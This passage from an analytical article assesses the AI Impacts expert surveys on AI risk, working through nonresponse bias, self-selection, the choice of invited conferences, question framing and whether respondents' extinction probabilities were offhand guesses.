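The 2024 round, with 1,580 researchers in its analysis, was also more than twice the size of the 2022 one, so critics can no longer blame the result on a handful of answers. About 47 percent of the people who answered some version of the extinction question in 2023 gave a probability of at least 10 percent. Campaigners would be right to say that nearly half of the researchers surveyed that year put the risk that high, as long as "the risk" included permanent disempowerment as well as extinction. The same may not be true of AI researchers in general, because the much larger number who never took the survey might have answered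 differently.

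## Do low response rates and self-selection distort the results?

About 15,700 of the researchers whom AI Impacts reached in 2023 answered no questions, more than five for every one who did. In January 2024, a reader commented on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a post about the results, that many AI researchers don't seem very concerned about the risks. The reader argued that these researchers may not have opened the survey and would probably have answered it differently from the respondents.

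Self-selection is a more serious objection than the complaint about 162 people. Researchers who think AI could end humanity have a reason to spend 15 minutes on a survey about its future, while those who find the subject silly have little reason beyond the $50. If many people acted on those motives, the survey's size wouldn't help, because 2,778 self-selected respondents can be as unrepresentative as 162.

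Self-selection can have a very large effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a poll of the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk, which used a slightly altered version of the ESPAI's general extinction question. Before the event, the mean answer was 50.5 percent and the median was between 40 and 60 percent, compared with a mean of 16.2 percent and a median of 5 percent in the 2023 ESPAI. Some of the gap must have other causes, since most of the audience probably weren't AI researchers, they chose from ranges instead of typing a number, and they answered more than two years later. But people who attend an event on AI risk are clearly not a representative sample of any wider group.

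Self-selection was more limited in ESPAI because AI Impacts contacted a fixed list of people, though they could still choose whether to reply.

### What the missing answers could do

Survey methodologists have a simple formula for nonresponse bias, the error that arises when people who answer differ in opinion from people who don't. Let *r* be the share of invited people who answer, *A* their average answer, and *N* the average that the others would have given. The average for everyone invited is *rA* + (1 − *r*)*N*. Subtracting this from *A*, the published figure, leaves the bias:

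bias = (1 − *r*) × (*A* − *N*)

Nonresponse bias is the share of people who didn't respond, which was 85% in 2023, multiplied by the difference in opinion between those who responded and those who didn't. Nobody knows that difference. If it is zero, there is no bias, however many people didn't respond.

The formula works for shares as well as averages. In 2023, 38 percent of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10 percent chance. The table shows what that share would be among everyone invited, under different assumptions about the people who didn't answer.

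| Nonrespondents who would have given at least 10% | Everyone invited | Error in the published 38% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6% | 32 points too high |
| 10% | 14% | 24 points too high |
| 19% | 22% | 16 points too high |
| 38% | 38% | none |
| 100% | 91% | 53 points too low |

Without any assumption about the researchers who didn't respond, the true share could be anywhere from 6 to 91 percent. Neither extreme is believable, but the response rate alone can't narrow the range. Defending or rejecting the 38 percent figure requires evidence about the nonrespondents.

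If researchers who put the risk at 10 percent or more were twice as likely to reply as everyone else (24 percent against 12 percent), their true share would be about 23 percent. That is much lower than the 38 percent of respondents who gave such an answer, but still nearly a quarter of the field.

The median of 5 percent is more sensitive to nonresponse than the finding that a sizeable minority gave 10 percent or more. On the same question, 58 percent of respondents gave at least 5 percent. If fewer than 49 percent of the nonrespondents would have done so, the median for everyone invited drops below 5 percent, though not necessarily far below. A difference of nine points between the two groups is enough, and it's easy to imagine one that large.

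### Is 15 percent unusually low?

The response rate to Grace and colleagues' survey is not low for a survey of this kind. They cite a 2003 industry paper that found a median response rate of 26 percent across 199 surveys, with lower rates for longer invitation lists. For a list of over 20,000 people, its results would imply a rate of around 10 percent. More recent surveys of scientists can have much lower rates. For *State of peer review 2024* (2024), IOP Publishing wrote to 94,884 researchers and received 3,046 responses, about 3 percent, despite offering a prize draw and promising to plant trees.

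A normal response rate isn't much of a defence, though, since normal surveys can be biased too. In a 2008 meta-analysis of 59 studies with some independent information about nonrespondents, Robert Groves and Emilia Peytcheva found that a survey's response rate was a poor guide to its bias. Much of the variation in bias was between questions in the same survey, so a survey could be accurate on one subject and badly wrong on another. J. Michael Brick and Roger Tourangeau reanalysed the data in 2017 and found a somewhat stronger connection between response rates and bias when they compared whole surveys. Most of the surveys in the meta-analysis also had far higher response rates than the ESPAI, so the 2008 finding is weak evidence about a survey where 85 percent of people didn't respond.

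In 2012 the Pew Research Center compared its own telephone polls, which by then had a response rate of about 9 percent, with large government surveys that most people answer. The two agreed on many subjects, but 55 percent of the people Pew reached had done volunteer work in the past year, against 27 percent in the government data. People who volunteer seem to be more likely to answer polls.

A low response rate is most likely to distort a survey's results when the thing being measured is also a reason to take part. In the ESPAI, this would mean that researchers replied because they were concerned about AI risk. That could happen on a large scale only if they knew or guessed that the survey was about risk.

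### What could people tell from the e-mail?

Only 492 of the nonrespondents in 2023 opened the survey. The other 97 percent or so never saw the questions, so the wording can't have kept them from responding. Most could judge the survey only by the e-mails, if they read them.

The e-mails didn't mention risk, but Grace and colleagues acknowledge that the invitations contained other clues: the names of some organisers, their affiliations and links to earlier rounds. By October 2023, the 2022 survey had appeared in the New York Times and in a widely watched talk, so some researchers must have recognised it. Katja Grace argues in the AI Impacts FAQ that the linked pages didn't emphasise extinction. The 2016 abstract, for example, dealt only with dates. That makes the subject harder to guess, but only for researchers who didn't already know about the survey.

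Her better argument is that AI Impacts was almost unknown in 2016, so few people could have replied or refused because of its reputation. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* gives that round's response rate as 21 percent, the highest of the four. The median for an extremely bad outcome was 5 percent, the same as in 2022 and 2023. If the group's later fame had attracted worried researchers and put off the rest, the median should have risen. Opinion in the field may have moved the other way and hidden the effect, but there's no particular reason to think so.

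In 2022, Grace also informally tested small batches of invitations with different combinations of logos and affiliations, including Oxford, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group known for warning that AI could kill everyone. Every combination of logos got a response rate of 8 or 9 percent before reminders. Response rates varied more with the affiliations listed, but in no pattern that made sense to her. Oxford alone did especially well, while Oxford with the Future of Humanity Institute did especially badly.

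This is weak evidence, and Grace says it wasn't a careful experiment. She was trying to raise the response rate, so she changed other parts of the invitation along the way and favoured the versions that seemed to work. She also doesn't discuss the possibility that a MIRI logo could attract ten worried researchers and put off ten unworried ones, which would leave the response rate unchanged but badly skew the answers. To detect that, she would have had to compare the answers given under each logo, not just the response rates.

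For comparison, *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) reports on a survey of experts that was openly about AI risk. AI safety specialists made up 35.6 percent of the people invited and 38.2 percent of those who answered. With only 76 respondents, that is about two more specialists than their share of the invitations would predict. So even when the topic was obvious, the specialists with the most obvious reason to worry weren't much more likely to reply. The figures don't show whether the more worried people within each specialty were more likely to reply.

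### Which groups answered less often

Survey organisers can use publication records and web pages to compare people who responded with people who didn't. In 2016 the organisers compared 406 respondents with 399 randomly chosen nonrespondents and found only small differences in citations, seniority, gender and country of origin. They repeated the comparison in 2023 with 369 respondents and 589 nonrespondents, and some of the differences were larger.

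| Group | How common among respondents | Their answers on catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Work in industry | 61% as common as among nonrespondents | Median 5% on the extinction question, the same as academics |
| Women | 66% as common as among nonrespondents | Less extreme in both directions |
| At least 1,000 citations | Answered at 69% of the overall rate | 59% gave an extremely bad outcome at least 5%, against 58% of all participants |
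| People in Asia | Answered at 84% of the overall rate | Median 10% on the extinction question for those who took their first degree there, against 5% for Europe and North America |

The FAQ describes the figure for women as a share of the overall response rate, but the paper's figure compares respondents with nonrespondents. The two measures differ only slightly. If 15 percent of everyone answered, the paper's figures imply that about 10 percent of both women and industry researchers did.

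None of these gaps could have raised the results by much. Industry researchers were the most underrepresented, but their median was the same as everyone else's. Women make up only about a tenth of the field, so weighting them correctly would barely change the total. Researchers with Asian degrees were more worried than the rest, so their low response rate, if anything, lowered the results.

The skeptics have a slightly better case when it comes to senior researchers. Margaret Mitchell suspected that the sample had too many junior researchers, and she was right that highly cited researchers answered less often. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reported the same pattern in a 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers, and also found academics more willing to answer than industry staff. In the ESPAI, worry falls a little with time in the field, but 48 percent of participants with at least 20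 years' experience still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 percent chance, ten points fewer than among participants overall. Citations made hardly any difference, and 56 percent of participants with over 10,000 citations gave such an outcome at least a 5 percent chance.

The demographic comparison has limited value because a researcher's age, sex and employer are poor predictors of their opinion of AI risk. Two professors of the same age at the same university can disagree completely, and if only the worried one replies, the comparison will show no bias. The organisers acknowledged in their paper on the 2016 round that they couldn't rule out bias from things they hadn't measured. The comparison does rule out the possibility that the results come from surveying the wrong mix of students, professors and company staff, but it can't rule out selection by opinion within each of those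 groups.

### People who had barely thought about it

The survey asked participants how much they had thought about "social impacts of smarter-than-human machines". This comes closer to measuring the motive skeptics worry about, which is concern about the subject, because someone who can't remember ever thinking about it probably didn't take the survey for that reason.

Only 10.3 percent chose the top answer, "a great deal", which the survey explained as a particular interest. Grace treats this as a rough upper limit on the share of respondents who belong to the AI safety community, which works to prevent such disasters. She thinks its members probably are overrepresented, because several wrote in to check that their colleagues had been invited. But there are too few of them to produce the headline result. Even if all of them gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10 percent chance, removing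 them would leave 31 percent of the remaining participants giving it at least 10 percent and 53 percent giving it at least 5 percent, so the median would not change.

A skeptic could reply that concern isn't confined to people with a special interest. About four in ten participants (1,113) said they had thought about these impacts "a lot" or "a great deal". That seems high for a random sample of people who publish on machine learning, although nobody knows the figure for nonrespondents.

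Grace responds by looking only at respondents who had thought about the subject "a little" or "very little". At most, it had come up in conversation a few times. Their median answer to the extinction question was 5 percent, the same as for the whole sample. Those who had thought a lot gave a median of 9 percent.

The best evidence in the survey's favour comes from the respondents who don't care much about the topic. If most nonrespondents don't care much about it either, these respondents are the best available stand-ins for them. About 34 percent of this group gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of roughly 10 percent or more. If every nonrespondent had answered as this group did, the share for everyone invited would be about 35 percent, compared with 38 percent among those who responded.

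But the respondents who had given AI risk little thought still chose to reply, so they may differ from uninterested people who didn't. The argument also doesn't account for people who have thought about AI risk at length and decided that it's nonsense. Hubert Dreyfus, who refused Müller and Bostrom's questionnaire, had spent decades thinking about AI. People like him won't be in the group that had given the risk little thought, and they would probably delete the e-mail.

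One of the paper's tables seems to support the skeptics. Grace and colleagues report that 71 percent of respondents who had thought a lot about the subject put the chance of an extremely bad outcome above 10 percent, compared with 34 percent of those who had thought little about it. If those figures were right, interest and worry would be strongly correlated, and a modest surplus of interested respondents could distort the results badly.

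It can't be right that 71 percent of this group answered above 10 percent, because another table puts the group's median at 5 percent. The table's figures also don't fit the total of about 1,030 participants who gave at least 10 percent on this question. Its two groups would account for about 1,000 of them, leaving only about 30 among the 900 or more people who had thought a moderate amount.

The most likely explanation is that someone swapped two numbers. The same table gives 41 percent as the share of people who had thought a lot and gave more than a 10 percent chance to an extremely *good* outcome. If the 41 belongs to the bad outcome and the 71 to the good one, and "more than" should read "at least", the figures are consistent. The people who had thought a moderate amount then come out at 37 to 39 percent, between the other two groups. On that reading, interest in the subject goes with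 only slightly more worry, 41 percent against 34, and what looked like the skeptics' best piece of data no longer supports them.

### What outsiders can check

Nearly all of this defence comes from the people who ran the survey, and Grace has an obvious stake in it. But readers can check some of her claims, because she and her colleagues preregistered their 2023 analysis and released the anonymised answers. Ben Weinstein-Raun also published a reanalysis for AI Impacts, with open-source code, in December 2024.

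Anyone with that data can recompute the medians by amount of prior thought, check whether the two numbers were swapped, and see how answers vary with seniority or region. The rest is harder to verify. The released data doesn't cover people who didn't respond, so outsiders would have to repeat the search for nonrespondents' details. The account of the logo trials is based on Grace's recollection of an untidy process.

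### People who refused because of their views

Some researchers, including Thomas Dietterich, did not take part because of their views. His absence, and the absence of others who share his reasons, makes the published numbers too high. Margaret Mitchell's case is less clear because she ignores such e-mails whatever their subject. Her absence would cause bias only if people who do the same tend to share her doubts about the survey.

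For the 2024 round, AI Impacts added a link that let people explain why they weren't taking part. Only 12 of the nearly 20,000 people invited used it. Two of them said, among other reasons, that they thought such research would lead to campaigns to slow AI down or to attention to long-term risks at the expense of present ones, and they wanted to prevent that. From evidence like this, Grace guesses that opinion might explain about 10 percent of nonresponse, though she doubts it's that high.

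Twelve volunteers can't establish a percentage, but her claim that the effect would be small can be tested. Suppose that in 2023 a tenth of the nonrespondents refused out of disbelief and would all have put the risk at zero, while the rest resembled the respondents. The share giving an extremely bad outcome at least a 10 percent chance would fall from 38 to 35 percent, and the share giving it at least 5 percent would fall from 58 to 53. The median would still be 5 percent. If a fifth had refused for that reason, the share giving at least 5 percent would fall to about 48 percent, and the median would fall below 5.

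Expert surveys may also overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods. That could make the predicted dates too early. The effect on answers about catastrophe is unclear, since a person who expects very powerful AI may look forward to it, dread it, or both.

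### People the survey never invited

Critics also object to the list of people invited, which is a separate problem from nonresponse because even a perfect response rate would have missed anyone not on the list. The formula for this bias is much the same, but it uses the share of the field left off the list instead of the share who didn't answer.

The 2023 AI Impacts survey didn't reach about 15 percent of the authors whose names had been collected (3,300 of 21,800), because their email addresses were missing or no longer worked. Many were probably students who had graduated and lost their university accounts, and nothing suggests that they had unusual views on extinction.

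Margaret Mitchell objected to AI Impacts' deliberate choice to leave out the main conferences on AI ethics. Many researchers in that field think talk of extinction distracts from harms AI is already doing, so including them would probably have lowered the numbers. The effect would have been small unless those conferences had supplied a large part of the list. If AI Impacts had reached 1,000 people in addition to its 18,459, and none of them had given an extremely bad outcome at least a 10 percent chance, the share of respondents who did would have fallen from 38 percent to 36.

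Technical conferences are the right place to find respondents if the survey aims to learn what people who build AI systems think. If it aims to learn what the people best informed about AI's effects on society think, Mitchell has a point, and the survey should probably include economists and security specialists as well.

The other gap is staff at the leading AI companies, who know the most about the newest systems. These companies publish less than they used to at the six venues, and their staff who do publish may reply less often, if they resemble industry researchers in general. Portfolio stresses that the sample doesn't represent the AI industry as a whole. It's hard to say whether their absence raises or lowers the results. Industry and academic respondents gave the same median in 2023, but researchers at leading laboratories aren't typical industry researchers, and a few have publicly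 given numbers much higher than 5 percent. Their absence is a good reason to call the ESPAI a survey of published researchers, but it doesn't justify assuming that the true figure is lower.

AI Impacts changed its list of venues once, expanding it from two to six in 2023. Researchers who published at the added venues held opinions similar to those of researchers at the original two, which is some evidence that the choice of venues matters little. But all six are technical venues, so this doesn't show what ethicists or laboratory staff would have said.

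### The 2024 round

The response rate has fallen in every round, from 21 percent in 2016 to 17, 15 and then 10 percent, which widens the bounds on how all the invited researchers would have answered. In the latest round, 51 percent of respondents across the three versions of the extinction question put the chance at 10 percent or more. Because only 10 percent of those invited responded, the share among everyone invited could be anywhere from 5 to 95 percent.

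Self-selection matters more this time because the median changed. In 2023, when the median was steady, a skeptic had to argue that the same bias had been there all along. In 2024 the median doubled while fewer people answered, as would be expected if less worried researchers had started to lose interest in the survey. A small change in who answered could have been enough. In 2023, about 47 percent of respondents gave a probability of at least 10 percent. If opinion hadn't moved, but the response rate among researchers with that level of worry had risen by about 17 percent relative to everyone else's, that share would have reached 51 percent.

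Neither the AI Impacts announcement nor the detailed account in Portfolio mentions a new comparison with nonrespondents or a breakdown by prior thought. Until the organisers provide those, the 2023 checks support the 2024 results only indirectly. They make it unlikely that the whole finding is an artefact, because the method was nearly the same, but they can't show that the increase is real.

### A test that could settle it

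AI Impacts may already have data that would help show whether concern about AI made people more likely to respond. In the 2023 pilot, people offered $50 were substantially more likely to answer than those who weren't. Money attracts people who don't care about the topic, so if concern drives participation, the unpaid respondents should have been more worried than the paid ones. Grace and colleagues report the effect on response rates but not whether the two groups' answers differed. The comparison would be rough, since each group probably supplied only 100 or 150 answers and the organisers soon offered the unpaid group the money too, but it could still reveal a difference of 15 points or more.

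A proper test would pay far fewer people much more each, as Grace suggests in the AI Impacts FAQ. The organisers could pick 400 names at random from the list, offer each person $500, and keep calling those who don't reply. If 70 percent took part, the survey would get 280 responses, with a margin of error of about 6 points, for $140,000. Paying some 2,000 people $50 each in 2023 cost around $100,000, so this budget is realistic.

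If offering $500 raised the response rate to 70 percent, the range of possible results would shrink a great deal. If 38 percent of these respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 percent or more, the share among everyone on the list would have to be between 27 and 57 percent, whatever the nonrespondents think. If only 15 or 20 percent did, the skeptics would have been right that worried researchers were more likely to respond. Nobody can be sure that $500 would bring in 70 percent. When Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 nonrespondents by personal e-mail, without mentioning money, only three responded. Some people, perhaps including Dietterich, would refuse any payment, but they would be part of a missing 30 percent instead of a missing 85 percent.

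## Did the questions push respondents towards alarming answers?

Even with replies from every invited researcher, the results could mislead if the questions steered respondents. Survey methodologists call this a framing effect, a change in answers caused by a question's wording or format rather than its substance.

Thomas Dietterich objects that some questions made respondents assume high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would exist. Tim van Erven says the scenarios left out what the AI could do, and how and when it would cause a catastrophe. Nirit Weiss-Blatt finds the term "disempowerment" too vague. A group at University College London thinks that asking for probabilities hides how unsure researchers are and what else worries them.

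AI Impacts expected framing effects and randomly assigned its question wordings, so some, but not all, of these complaints can be checked against data.

### Assuming that HLMI will exist

Dietterich told Scientific American that when a question starts by assuming HLMI, almost any result could support alarming conclusions. He's right that the question about extremely bad outcomes assumes HLMI. Its answers are therefore conditional probabilities, meaning the chance of such an outcome if HLMI exists.

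Suppose a researcher gives HLMI a 30 percent chance of ever existing, and thinks that if it does, there is a 20 percent chance of an extremely bad result. She should answer 20 percent. But her overall probability of a disaster caused by HLMI is 0.3 × 0.2, or 6 percent. A journalist who writes that she sees a 20 percent chance of disaster has more than tripled her estimate. Her full estimate would also include any danger from weaker AI:

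P(disaster) = P(HLMI) × P(disaster if HLMI) + P(no HLMI) × P(disaster if no HLMI)

Some researchers do have such doubts. In *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), the UCL group reports that 51 percent of respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence is inevitable, while 24 percent disagreed. But someone can think it likely without thinking it inevitable. Even a researcher who gave HLMI only a 50 percent chance of ever arriving would halve her answer, for example from 5 percent to 2.5 percent. The misreading matters most for people who think HLMI is very unlikely.

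The extinction question doesn't ask respondents to assume HLMI. If that assumption had produced the alarming results, answers to the extinction question should have been lower. But in 2023, 47 percent of respondents gave a probability of at least 10 percent on the general version of that question, compared with 38 percent on the extremely-bad-outcome question, and the medians were the same. The comparison is imperfect because the two questions also differ in format and in how they describe the outcome. Still, Dietterich's objection can't explain the extinction figures, which news reports cite most often, though it does apply to the "48 percent" from 2022.

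Dietterich also complained more broadly that many of the questions come from the point of view of people worried about AI. Some do. Two blocks of questions, for example, present an argument without a counterargument. One summarises Stuart Russell's argument that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want", and then asks how important the problem is. The other sets out the argument that AI could speed up technological progress more than tenfold, and asks how likely it is to be right.

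But AI Impacts also asked a question that leans the other way, about the extent to which people's concerns about future AI risks are due to misunderstandings of AI research. According to Grace and colleagues, 55 percent of those asked in 2023 answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". The question about extremely bad outcomes also listed as many good outcomes as bad ones. The questionnaire devotes a lot of space to the worriers' arguments, but skeptical respondents had plenty of chances to disagree.

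### No mechanism, capability or date

Van Erven's complaint partly conflicts with Dietterich's. A question that specifies what an AI system can do has to ask people to suppose that such a system exists, which is what Dietterich dislikes. The extremely-bad-outcome question does this, and its definition of HLMI is quite precise. The extinction question avoids the assumption by referring only to "future AI advances", which leaves the capabilities open. Dietterich therefore has a point about the first question and Van Erven about the second, and the median answer to both was 5 percent in 2023.

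The effect of the missing date is easy to test, because one version of the extinction question specifies a hundred years. On that version, 41 percent of respondents gave a probability of at least 10 percent, compared with 47 percent on the general version. The gap is probably too large to be chance, but some of it isn't a framing effect, since a deadline should lower the answer a little. The median was 5 percent on both versions, so the lack of a deadline had little influence on the results. Weiss-Blatt had also complained about the missing date in the 2022 survey, before the hundred-year version existed.

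The loss-of-control version comes closest to naming a mechanism. Its median answer was 10 percent in both 2022 and 2023, against 5 percent for the general version, whereas naming a cause should have lowered the answers if vagueness had inflated them. In 2023, 51 percent of respondents gave at least 10 percent, four points more than on the general version. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten, so it is weak evidence by itself, but the difference went the same way in both rounds. If the difference is real, it is a framing effect in which the narrower wording produced more alarming answers, the opposite of what Van Erven's complaint would suggest.

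"Human inability to control future advanced AI systems" isn't much of a mechanism, though, because it leaves out how people would lose control and what the systems would then do. A question that took respondents through a detailed chain of events might get much lower answers. In 2023, AI Impacts listed eleven traits that some leading AI systems might have by 2043, and the median respondent gave only one of them, "take actions to attain power", less than an even chance. If a catastrophe needs four steps, and each has a 40 percent chance once the previous ones have happened, the chance of all four is about 2.6 percent.

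That calculation could also mislead in the other direction, since disaster might happen in many ways and a single chain of events covers only one. A fair test would have to ask about several chains. AI Impacts hasn't run such a test, so nobody knows whether describing a detailed mechanism would raise or lower respondents' estimates.

### What counts as disempowerment?

In Techdirt, Weiss-Blatt put a question mark and an exclamation mark after "disempowerment of the human species". The phrase covers very different futures. One researcher might imagine machines making every important decision while people live comfortably but can never take power back. Another might imagine something closer to slavery. The words "similarly permanent and severe" are supposed to exclude anything much milder than extinction, but people can disagree about what counts as similar.

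The question combined extinction with permanent disempowerment, so the same answer could mean different things. One researcher who answered 10 percent might put 1 percent on extinction and 9 percent on disempowerment, while another might put all 10 on extinction. Tristan Harris treated the combined figure as the chance of extinction when he wrote on Twitter that half of the researchers saw a 10 percent chance that "EVERYONE DIES". Headline writers did the same when they reported a 5 percent chance of extinction.

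Katja Grace concedes in the AI Impacts FAQ that the broader wording makes it unclear how much probability respondents put on literal extinction. She chose it to cover outcomes that would effectively be the end of humanity even if some people survived. She thinks there is some evidence that extinction accounts for a low fraction of the probability, because several respondents wrote in about other outcomes, and AI researchers often seem more concerned about those. She also warns that the shorthand "risk of extinction" can mislead, because people may think of different causes for extinction than for the other outcomes.

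The figure for extinction alone should be lower, but AI Impacts has not asked about it separately, so its data can't show how much lower. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 forecasting study in which the median AI expert put the chance of literal extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent. That study also had different participants and a different deadline, so the wording may not explain the gap.

Before adding new questions, AI Impacts tested them for clarity by interviewing AI researchers and students, and by asking test-takers to explain aloud what they took each question to mean as they went through the survey. This is a good way to catch confusing wording, but it's less useful for catching leading questions, because people can understand a leading question and still be influenced by it. Grace's FAQ doesn't report what the test-takers thought "disempowerment" meant, which would have been the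 most useful thing to know here.

This complaint is correct about the headlines, but it doesn't show that the researchers were unconcerned. Most people would consider permanent and severe disempowerment a catastrophe too.

### Asking for probabilities

O'Donovan and colleagues object to the survey's "probabilistic, predictive and expert framing". They think it reveals little about how varied or uncertain researchers' views are, and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk.

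Respondents could type any number from 0 to 100, and their answers varied across the whole range. In 2023, 64 percent of participants gave some probability to both an extremely good and an extremely bad outcome, which is hard to describe as false certainty.

The UCL group has a better case on uncertainty, because the survey doesn't show how firmly people hold their estimates of extinction risk. One researcher may answer 5 percent after years of study and be hard to argue out of it, while another may pick 5 percent in two seconds and be just as happy with 1 or 20. The survey records the same answer for both. AI Impacts asks each person for only one number on extinction. For dates it asks for three points, such as the years by which HLMI has a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of existing, which shows how wide a range the person has in mind.

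The complaint about other concerns applies to the extinction question but not to the questionnaire as a whole. In 2023, 1,345 participants rated eleven possible harms over the next thirty years. False information, including deepfakes, ranked highest, with 86 percent saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. Portfolio reports 83 percent for the same item in the 2024 round, compared with 46 and 43 percent for two items about powerful AI with badly set goals, one of which explicitly involves a catastrophe. These ratings involve no probabilities, and participants could add another concern, as 115 did in 2023.

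The ratings also have a weakness. Grace and colleagues point out that a person might rate a harm as very concerning because it is likely, because it would be terrible, or both. Asking for a probability separates likelihood from severity. Neither format is neutral, and O'Donovan and colleagues acknowledge that respondents will interpret even carefully designed questions differently.

### Decades apart on the same event

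The clearest framing effects in the survey concern dates. AI Impacts asks one random group when HLMI (machines that can do all tasks) will be feasible, and another when full automation of labour (machines that can do all occupations) will be feasible. Since occupations consist of tasks, the combined forecasts for the two should be similar, but they have never been within fifty years of each other.

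| Round | Even chance of HLMI | Even chance of full automation of labour | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Grace and colleagues say they don't know why the answers to the two questions differed. They note that only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. They also note that people who got the full-automation question had first estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had tried to think of one of the last jobs that would be automated. Having just thought about a job that seemed hard to automate, they may have found it harder to imagine machines doing everything.

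*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* also treats the 2023 gap as a framing effect, but it mistakenly uses Müller and Bostrom's definition of HLMI, under which machines only have to carry out most human professions as well as a typical person. Much of the gap would make sense under that definition, because automating most professions is easier than automating all of them, but it is much harder to justify under the definition AI Impacts used.

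Another experiment asked about the same event in two formats. Half of the participants estimated the year by which HLMI would reach a given probability, and the other half estimated its probability by a given year. In 2023, people using the first format expected an even chance of HLMI within 17 years, and people using the second expected it within 34. The second format also produced later dates in the 2016 and 2022 rounds.

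Critics can fairly complain that the HLMI date gets most of the attention because it's earlier and more dramatic than the full-automation date. In her 2022 blog post for AI Impacts, Grace said that her headline forecast "biasedly" left out the full-automation answers. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* combines both sets of answers and finds that the median expert gives full automation of tasks or occupations only a 20 percent chance by 2048. The HLMI question alone produced a 50 percent chance by 2047, but the reanalysis also summarises the answers differently, so the wording may not explain the whole difference.

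### Do unstable dates make the risk figures unreliable?

Weiss-Blatt quotes an interviewer who asked Grace whether anyone should pay attention to the results when the framing changed the answers so much. Grace replied that noisy answers can still be good evidence "if you kind of average them all together". Averaging helps when some wordings push answers up and others push them down, but it doesn't remove a bias that every wording shares.

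In defence of the risk figures, the three versions of the extinction question all gave medians of either 5 or 10 percent. This is direct evidence on the point in dispute, and the unstable forecasts of when HLMI will arrive don't undermine it. A researcher may have no idea whether HLMI is 20 or 90 years away and still have a steady opinion about how dangerous it would be.

But the stable medians don't make up for the unstable dates either, because they come from a much less demanding test. The versions of the extinction question differ by only a few words, while the two questions about dates differ in their definitions, their assumptions and the questions that came just before. Nobody has tested changes that large to the extinction question. The closest thing to such a test is the extremely-bad-outcome question. In 2023 its median was the same as the general extinction question's, but its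 mean was 9 percent instead of 16, so the change of format affected the high answers more than the typical one.

Comparing the three versions can't show the effect of features they all share. Every version of the extinction question names the catastrophe and asks how likely it is. None asks for the chance that humanity survives and stays in control, which should give the same result when subtracted from 100 but might not. All three also ask for a percentage. In one experiment, members of the public gave vastly lower numbers when they answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing examples of rare events.

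All three versions of the extinction question also come near the end of the survey, after the question about extremely bad outcomes has already mentioned human extinction. By then, participants have spent several minutes thinking about very powerful AI, and some have probably read Russell's argument. AI Impacts has no group that answered the extinction question first.

Grace points out that half of the participants rated everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey mentioned extinction. The software chose that half at random, which made this an experiment. If thinking about ordinary harms makes extinction seem more or less likely, the two halves should have answered the question about extremely bad outcomes differently. Anyone can check this in the public data.

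AI Impacts could test most of the other shared features in its next survey without inviting more people. It could randomly split participants into four equal groups. The first would get the usual question, the second would get a question only about literal extinction, the third would estimate the chance that humanity stays in control, and the fourth would get the extinction question first. If about as many people answered as in 2024, each group would have around 370 people and a margin of error of about 5 points.

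The data so far show that the extinction figures don't depend on assuming HLMI and that the missing deadline made little difference. Weiss-Blatt is right that the figures don't measure extinction alone, and the UCL group is right that a single percentage can't show how firmly anyone holds a view. Van Erven's demand for a mechanism remains mostly untested. Dietterich's suspicion that merely asking about extinction makes it seem more plausible is also mostly untested, because every version of the question asks about it.

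## Were the answers offhand guesses?

Participants in the ESPAI spend about 15 minutes on the whole questionnaire, and only a small part of that on the extinction question. AI Impacts asks a random subset of them open-ended follow-up questions, but most enter a number without having to give a reason for it.

Thomas Dietterich doubts that most respondents analyzed the risk carefully, and he is probably right. Katja Grace, writing for AI Impacts, calls the answers guesses herself and sees "little reason to think these forecasts are highly reliable".

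The dispute is over what kind of guess the answers are. A respondent may have a real but hasty opinion that AI could go terribly wrong, and write 5 percent to express it roughly. Or she may have no opinion, and make up a number because the form has a box for one. Survey researchers call this second kind of answer a non-attitude. If most answers were like that, the public would learn almost nothing from them about what AI researchers think.

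### Researchers who don't act worried

One argument that the answers were offhand guesses is based on how researchers behave. About half the respondents to the ESPAI put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 percent or more, yet most machine-learning researchers carry on with ordinary work and say little about extinction in public. If half the engineers on a bridge thought it had at least a 10 percent chance of collapsing, they would presumably stop building it. So perhaps the researchers don't believe their own estimates. They may distrust abstract arguments about technology that doesn't exist yet, and ignore the possibility of catastrophe until they answer a survey about it.

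AI Impacts' own results give this some support. In 2024, 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance on the extinction question, but only 34 percent said a slower pace of AI progress would make them most optimistic. Even if everyone who preferred a slower pace was in the first group, about a third of that group must have preferred something else.

Staying in the field is weak evidence that researchers don't believe their own answers. A doctoral student can think AI has a 10 percent chance of ending in disaster and also think that her quitting would make no difference. She may expect enormous benefits, or be waiting for someone more senior to raise the alarm. Plenty of people who think climate change is dangerous still fly. The general version of the extinction question also has no deadline, and someone who fears what AI might do in the 23rd century has little reason to change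 jobs now.

The argument makes it likely that many respondents hold these beliefs loosely. A more useful way to find out whether they hold them at all is to ask the same question in different words and see whether their answers change.

### From 2 percent to one in 30 million

The best evidence that such numbers don't hold up comes from members of the public. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experts on various threats to humanity debated "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate records in forecasting contests. For comparison, the organisers also surveyed 912 college graduates recruited through Prolific, an online platform for research participants.

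The researchers first asked the graduates for percentages. They then went back to the same group with ten examples of known probabilities and asked them to fill in the X in "1-in-X". The examples included a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million).

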